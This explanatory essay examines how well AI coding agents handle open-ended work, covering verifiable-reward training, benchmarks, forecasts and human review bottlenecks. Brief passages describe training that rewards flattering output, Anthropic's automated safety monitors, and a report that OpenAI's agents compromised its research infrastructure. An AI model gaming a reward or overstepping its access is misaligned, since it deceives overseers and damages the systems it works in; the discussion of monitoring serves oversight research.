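Developers on real projects accept a larger share of agent work than METR's maintainers did. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that developers had merged 71% of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub. However, developers choose which jobs to give agents and can ask for corrections, so that rate is weak evidence of how well agents work unaided. Merged work can also have faults. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent changes and found that the odds of a change later needing a fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would.

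Human approval is also an imperfect standard, especially where the result can be measured, because reviewers can miss things that an automatic test would catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged agent changes that were supposed to make software faster. Only 18 did, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

### Why training may favour checkable work

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. With a verifiable reward, a program computes that reward, for example by running tests. In one common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training changes its parameters in the direction

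Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log π(yᵢ),

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt yᵢ, r̄ is the group's average reward and π(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives to that attempt. The gradient symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that would make the attempt more likely.

Suppose three of eight attempts pass the tests, so the average reward is 3/8. Each passing attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and becomes more likely, and each failing one gets −0.375. A tidy solution and a messy one get the same weight if both pass. If all eight pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however much the patches differ in quality.

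Maintainers could supply the missing reward, but they are slow and they disagree. Reviewing a million attempts at ten minutes each would take one person 83 working years. A single review is also unreliable. Suppose reviewers accept a good patch 68% of the time, the rate for METR's human patches, and a poor one 20% of the time. One review of each would rank them correctly 54% of the time, leave them tied 39% of the time and reverse them about 6% of the time.

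The argument for a lasting limit on open-ended problems is that if much of the recent progress comes from training with verifiable rewards, agents will improve fastest at tasks a program can check. They would get better at choosing a sensible design, or noticing that a request makes no sense in context, only as a side effect or through training on human judgement, which is slower and more expensive. Benchmarks with automatic graders would then overstate progress on such work, and the gap between scores and ability could keep growing.

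In the earlier METR comparison, patches that passed the hidden tests had faults in formatting, documentation and general quality about as often as patches that failed. This is weak evidence that making code work correctly does little to improve its other qualities, since only four patches passed.

### Months of checkable work

The fullest version of the argument from 2026 is *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), by a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It is based partly on the researcher's own experiments. The researcher built a scaffold and gave agents two large software projects that would take people 3 to 30 working years. After an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code quality was low, but one result matched or beat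 a commercial product in some respects and fell short in others.

The agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress on a machine-learning problem where others had already found the easy improvements. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. The researcher says "taste" and judgement are improving much more slowly than general agent skills.

Redwood Research estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. Given METR's 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, that implies roughly 240 hours, or six working weeks, for the easily checked tasks and four to six hours for the internal ones. These are one researcher's estimates, and others can't repeat the experiment because the post doesn't identify the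 two projects.

The researcher also suggests that training explains only part of the difference. An agent that can write and run tests can keep finding and fixing its mistakes as it works. The researcher therefore distinguishes tasks that agents can check themselves from tasks that only the developers can check, for instance with hidden tests during training. Performance seems to drop sharply from the first kind to the second, and much less from the second to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If that impression is right, a training reward helps an agent less than being able to test its own work. A project's size can also be misleading, because many huge software projects break down into small jobs that people with little knowledge of the whole could do.

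### Could the gap close?

One argument against a lasting limit is that skills transfer. A programmer who has fixed thousands of bugs usually learns something about design, and a model might too. Sonnet 4.5's better code quality fits this, but outsiders don't know whether Anthropic also trained it on quality directly. GPT-5 is a counterexample to automatic transfer, since it was nearly as good as Sonnet 4.5 at passing tests but clearly worse at writing code that maintainers wanted. The Redwood Research post is sceptical of transfer. It suggests that judgement comes mostly from pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

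A second model can also judge the work, as in FrontierCode, where a model grades qualities such as readability. A model also adapts the tests to the function names the agent chose, so that they aren't too narrow. Before using a criterion, its author tries to get a bad solution past it, as a lazy programmer might, then checks that a good but unusual solution doesn't fail. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, by their own count.

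This kind of grading takes a lot of work to set up. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours for the original 150. Once the criteria exist, a program can apply them to any number of attempts, which takes much less work than having a person grade each one. But a developer who wanted 10,000 such tasks for training would need about 200 working years to write them by hand.

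Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, has used written criteria to grade agents on understanding code instead of changing it. In its *SWE Atlas*, agents answer 124 questions about how real software behaves, such as what a mail server does when a destination stops responding. When the benchmark came out, the best models met every criterion on about 30% of the questions.

FrontierCode and SWE Atlas show that models can apply written standards in a test, but not that a model trained against such a grader would produce better work. Training reinforces anything that raises the reward, including flattering comments or a style the judge likes, and it involves far more attempts than one maintainer pretending to be lazy can make. METR wrote in 2025 that an important question is how well model judges can replace verifiable rewards on messier tasks. If model judges work well at scale, METR thinks the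 gap it found is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

Developers can also make more work testable. The clearest case is copying the behaviour of an existing program, because the original supplies the right answers. Maintainability also has effects that a program can measure later. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba built SWE-CI to measure them, as Journal du Net's *Dette technique* reports. An agent gets an old version of a project and develops it towards a newer one in up to 20 rounds, covering 233 days of human development on average. Poor decisions in an early round make later rounds harder. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided breaking working code in 76% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in 51% and GPT-5.2 in 23%.

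Agents can't always supply the tests themselves. *Merged, Not Measured* found that in 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a speed improvement also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that anything had changed. FrontierCode guards against this by requiring an agent's tests to fail on the original code. But a test can meet that requirement and still check for the wrong behavior, so someone has to decide what the software should do.

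The Redwood Research post predicts that easily checked tasks will make up only a modest part of research at AI companies. An agent can write a faster version of a precisely described experiment and compare its results with those of a slow version known to be correct. Deciding which experiment is worth running usually takes judgement, and checking that decision can require an expensive training run.

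### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The AI 2027 forecasters had to put a number of months on this problem. As Lifland and Jurkovic saw it, an agent that scores 1.5 on RE-Bench would still need close supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They listed what separates it from a "superhuman coder", their name for an AI that can do all of the best engineer's coding. The steps build on each other, and two professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates. These are the median months for each step, at the pace of AI progress in 2024:

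| Step after RE-Bench | What the agent can now do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex code | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No supplied feedback | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Work across several connected codebases | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
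| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland estimated the feedback step by multiplying three ranges. He guessed that taking away best-of-*k* and other intermediate feedback on RE-Bench would cost 1 to 18 months of progress. This would be 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are really hard to evaluate, so the full distance is 2 to 20 times longer. (He writes 2 to 10, but only 20 fits his percentages and his result.) Finally, he assumed that agents would have covered 50% to 90% of the distance while learning to handle month-long projects, which leaves 10% to 50%. With each range treated as an 80% interval of a lognormal distribution, the middle values multiply to

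√(1 × 18) × √(2 × 20) × √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 4.24 × 6.32 × 0.224 ≈ 6 months,

with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months. The interval is so wide that the median of six carries little weight.

Jurkovic guessed that best-of-*k* adds 4 to 8 months of progress to RE-Bench scores and accounts for about a third of the feedback problem. The whole problem would then amount to 12 to 24 months. He expected the earlier steps to have solved half of it, which leaves 6 to 12. His median is nevertheless 3 months. He called that number mostly intuitive and thought that training on easily checked tasks might transfer well. His other calculation, based on how far agents lagged on METR's messier tasks, also gave more than 3 months. For tasks under an hour, agents reached their best success rate on the messier ones 15 months after reaching the same rate on cleaner ones. For longer tasks, the lag was 7 months.

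The FutureSearch forecasters doubted that skill with supplied feedback would carry over so easily to work without it. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings and checking how the score changed, which doesn't work when there is no score. The forecasters also expected real projects to involve dozens of people whose wishes conflict and change. Schwarz calls feedback their biggest disagreement with the other two. He thinks that if a task takes people six months, producing training examples or verifying an agent's results could take about as long, so developers can hardly teach a model to do it much faster than that.

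The ten-month lag in METR's maintainer study falls between Lifland's six months and FutureSearch's 18, closer to Lifland's. But the study covers small repairs with a written issue, while the forecasters had in mind month-long projects with only a vague description. Schwarz's argument holds fully only if agents have to learn judgement from projects that long. If they can learn it from work that takes a day and that people can review in an hour, developers could collect the necessary feedback much sooner.

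## Does the need for human supervision limit agents on open-ended projects?

Human supervision still limits agents on most open-ended projects, but much less where tests can check the result. Agents may fail unless a person corrects them along the way, and even when they succeed, they may produce more work than people have time to review. Better models should need fewer corrections, but they also write more code for the same number of reviewers, which can make the review backlog worse.

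### How often people step in

The most direct evidence on corrections comes from AI companies, which can see how their own staff use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding-agent sessions in its research organisation up to July. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

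A success that involved human intervention did not necessarily need it. The intervention may have rescued an agent that was going wrong, but it may also have added a detail the researcher forgot to mention or sped up an agent that would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI has no comparable figure for people, and a new employee given a day-long task would usually get some advice too. However, the figure covers only successes, so if agents succeeded on 60% of these tasks, they completed fewer than 30% without help.

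In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's chart to estimate a stricter measure, the agents' 80% time horizon without help, and puts it at about 15 minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, measured on tidier tasks, was a little over an hour.

Naam's number is low but consistent with OpenAI's. If success rates fall with task length in the way METR usually finds, an agent with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes has a 50% horizon of about 75 minutes and roughly a one-in-five chance of finishing a six-hour task alone. If help from researchers raises that success rate above about 40%, most of the successes will have involved an intervention.

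Naam's measure probably understates what agents can do, because it gives them no credit for tasks where the researcher stepped in unnecessarily. He also reads the results as flat over 2026, while OpenAI says success rates generally rose from January to July. Both could be right if agents got better mainly at finishing tasks with some help.

Anthropic's figures look much better. A session counts as successful if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

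The two companies measure different things, so these figures don't show that Claude needs less help than OpenAI's models. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are instead of by length, and an open-ended question may take only half an hour to answer. Staff also learn what agents are good at and give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic's example of an open-ended task has a result that is easy to recognise. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Nobody knew in advance where the fault was, but Claude could reproduce the crash and confirm that it had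 gone away. An agent can use that kind of check to correct itself, but it has no similar check when someone asks whether a research direction is worth another month.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

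In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where a person closely directs Claude. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, which its own models rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that the field has no standard method. A model could give Claude too much credit, or miss decisions made in conversation and never written down. A constant bias would distort the 26% more than the rise from February. But if staff changed how they record their work as they used more agents, the trend would be unreliable too.

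The index also can't show whether the supervision was necessary. To reach AL5, an AI system has to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. A company that requires human approval before deployment will therefore record no work at AL5, even if its reviewers never find a mistake. It could reach AL5 on routine work by dropping that requirement, without any improvement in the model.

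The need for supervision matters for extrapolations. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended Anthropic's internal data forward and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. The mid-2027 date continues a trend in the data, but the end-of-year date assumes that agents will start working without supervision, which the index has not yet recorded.

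OpenAI's records suggest that high-level planning might be the slowest part of the work to change. Agents there now do more of every kind of research activity than in January, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but planning is still a very small fraction of the text they produce. Plans are short compared with code, so that fraction understates planning's share of the important work. Still, OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

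### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested models' judgement more directly, using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude. It found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour, gave various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea.

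Anthropic tested its models on moments it chose because the researcher had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two results show how much a supervisor still adds. Suppose the model has the better idea in 64% of the moments when the researcher takes a detour and in 20% of the others. It would then beat the researcher on most decisions only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours, and few experts take detours that often. A researcher who considers the model's suggestions and can recognise the good ones should do better than either alone. That is a reason to keep people involved even after models improve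 further, although reviewing the suggestions takes up the researcher's time.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't have already learned the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

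Two projects are a small sample. Even if the authors accepted half of all such results, they would reject both about one time in four. Authors may also prefer their own approach to a question they have spent months on, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers people submit. The experiment is still useful because it separates engineering from research. The agents wrote and ran everything themselves, so a lack of coding ability can't easily explain the rejections. This fits Anthropic's view that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals.

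### A huge project with one supervisor

Some very large projects already need little supervision. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in July 2026 that agents had rewritten it in a different programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The rewrite covered 535,496 lines of code.

The engineer can't have reviewed the code by reading all of it. If the new version is about as long as the old one, that would have meant reading more than 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, for 11 days. At a more realistic 300 lines an hour, it would have taken almost 1,800 hours, or about 45 working weeks. One engineer could supervise the project because nobody had to judge most of the code by reading it.

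Two things made the Bun port easy to check. The old program already did what the new one was supposed to do, so anyone unsure about a detail could run the old version and see. Bun also had a large collection of tests, written mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript. These tests run the finished program from the outside, so they work equally well on the old and new versions, whatever language each is written in. An agent could port a piece, run the tests, and use the failures to find its mistakes.

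The goal was also fixed, because Bun's developers had already decided over several years what it should do and which users' wishes to put first. Much of the work would also divide into pieces that agents could port separately.

Tests are less useful for judging how easy the new code will be for people to maintain, which will become clear only when developers have to change it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner also has an interest in showing what agents can do. Even so, the port is strong evidence that a project's size doesn't by itself determine how much supervision it needs. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had much smaller programs to write, but they failed because the researchers wanted something that no existing program or test could specify.

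### More code than people can review

Even if agents rarely need correcting, someone usually has to approve their work before others can use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of 802 developers, reports pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. If a team's total review time stays the same, each pull request gets less than half as much time as before. Reviewing each one as carefully as before would roughly double the total, for example from 30% of a team's time to 63%.

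A rise in pull requests doesn't show that the amount of work doubled, because agents might split the same work into smaller pieces. Software releases are closer to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

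If coding originally took 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times faster while everything else stayed the same would increase releases by 30%. The other 64% would include planning, testing, talking to users and preparing the release, as well as review. This calculation is rough because the 2.8 figure comes from the highest estimated increase, 180%, and because developers may now put more changes into each release or use agents for experiments they never intend to publish. The downloads suggest that releases are also limited by how much new software people want, which reviewers can't change.

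Anthropic has seen a similar gap in its own work. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck as the company produces more code.

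People who use AI tools can badly misjudge how much time they save. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

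Writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them evidently took more time than the tools saved. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, the agent patches that METR staff judged unready to merge in 2025 were for tasks from this trial. A developer with high standards has to repair or discard much of this kind of code. These developers also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would.

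Those tools are now old, and METR thinks that newer ones do make developers faster. But its follow-up can't show by how much. Some developers opted out because they would have had to do part of the work without AI. They probably gain the most from AI, so results from the remaining participants would understate the speedup. Others run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

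Nobody has run a comparable trial with AI researchers. The Decoder reports that METR says comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

### How much review can slow a project down

Time spent on human review limits how much agents can speed up a project. In a 100-hour project that includes 30 hours of review, agents that do the other work ten times faster cut it from 70 hours to 7. The whole project then takes 37 hours, which is only 2.7 times faster. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, the 30 hours of review would remain, so the project could be at most about 3.3 times faster.

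Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If review takes a share r of the original time, and everything else becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s).

As s grows, the second term in the denominator disappears and the speed-up approaches 1/r. The result depends heavily on the original share:

| Review's share of the original time | Everything else 2 times faster | Everything else 10 times faster | Maximum |
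|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |

If the share is 30%, making the agents ten times faster again (s = 100) would raise the speed-up only from 2.7 to 3.3. Human review would then take up nearly all of the project's time.

The calculation so far assumes that people wait while the agents work. But an engineer can review one project while agents work on another. As of mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. When people work this way, the hours they spend on each project, including time correcting agents, limit output.

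Suppose each project still takes 30 hours of review, plus 10 hours of guiding the agents. One person can then complete 2.5 projects in the 100 hours that a single project used to take. Halving the guidance time raises this to 2.9 projects, whereas halving the review time raises it to 4. The team would therefore gain more from easier review than from an agent that needs fewer corrections. The opposite would be true of a research project where guidance takes 30 hours and a final check takes 10.

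Rejected work tightens the limit. In METR's study of SWE-bench patches, maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. At those rates, reviewers would examine an average of 2.6 agent patches for each one they accepted, compared with 1.5 human patches. If they threw out every rejected patch and reviewed its replacement from scratch, the 100-hour project would need about 52 hours of review and 12 hours of agents' work, making it only 1.6 times faster. This case is pessimistic because real reviewers usually ask for a correction and check only what has changed. Still, it shows why agents that write acceptable code can save more time than agents that write faster.

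### Faster and lighter review

Review doesn't have to take a fixed amount of time. If each review becomes k times faster, the formula changes to

speed-up = 1 / (r/k + (1 − r)/s).

If review takes 30% of a project's original time and everything else becomes ten times faster, doubling the speed of review raises the overall speed-up from 2.7 times to 4.5 times. If AI reviewers could safely handle nine of every ten changes and people checked only the rest, the whole project would be ten times faster. The maximum possible speed-up, reached if all the other work took no time, would rise from 3.3 times to 33 times. These gains depend on whether people can safely spend that much less time on review.

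Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change before it can be merged. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result is good evidence that an AI reviewer adds something to human review.

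It is weak evidence that an AI reviewer could replace people. The test covered bugs that engineers had missed, so it doesn't show how often the tool would miss bugs that engineers catch. A replacement would have to catch those too. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the tool raises false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. Even as an addition to human review, the tool may not keep up with the growing amount of code. If Anthropic merged three times as many changes, and each was as likely as before to contain a bug that people miss, catching a third of those bugs would still leave twice as many incidents as before.

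People can also review code more lightly if it is reliably good. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, a reviewer could eventually treat Claude like a trusted colleague and read only the riskiest changes closely. But staff opinion is much weaker evidence than maintainers' judgments of unlabelled patches, which METR's study used, and the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged whether AI had saved them time.

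Anthropic's safety monitoring shows how few cases people might have to review. About 30,000 agents work at a time on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

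These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not clumsy design or a badly chosen experiment. Anthropic has published how many cases the system passes to people but not how many it misses, so the figures show that it needs little human review but not whether it is reliable. Applying the same method to ordinary code review would be harder because quality problems are much more common than dangerous actions. If one change in ten needs a person's attention, a filter can't safely send people only one in 2,000.

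Testing the code's behavior is often better than reading it, as the Bun port shows. When a correct version already exists to compare against, a short test replaces hours of reading.

Agents can also take over some of the help that people give one another. OpenAI says that fewer researchers now come to the office hours that several teams set up for technical problems, and that one team has stopped holding them. It also says that researchers are asking fewer questions in one of its main internal support channels. This saves experts time but doesn't reduce the need for a person to judge the results.

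Supervision may even have to become stricter as agents improve. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure during the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and restored it with significant new restrictions, which sharply reduced computation for reinforcement learning while teams adapted. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. An agent that makes fewer programming mistakes can still need close supervision, because its remaining mistakes or rule violations could do more damage.

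The best outside evidence on how much supervision slows AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks and estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

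Anthropic achieved this mainly by having AI assist its researchers rather than work on its own, so close supervision is compatible with a large speed-up. However, the gain is much smaller than staff report. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

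If both numbers were right, the formula would imply that about 45% of the company's work hadn't become any faster. That work could be review, but it could equally be waiting for experiments to run, which depends on computing power rather than coding speed.

METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Its published list of possible bottlenecks covers algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, and data, but not human review. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed the bottlenecks. The measured doubling may also overstate the company's progress, since it comes from tasks that are easy to verify.

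A doubled pace is also too small to show whether review limits Anthropic's speed. If review made up 30% of the company's work and could not get faster, speeding up the rest 3.5 times would double the overall pace, which would still be well below the maximum of 3.3 times the old rate. A company with no such limit could show the same doubling today. A limit would become visible later, if the pace levelled off near three times the old rate while agents kept producing more code and experiments.
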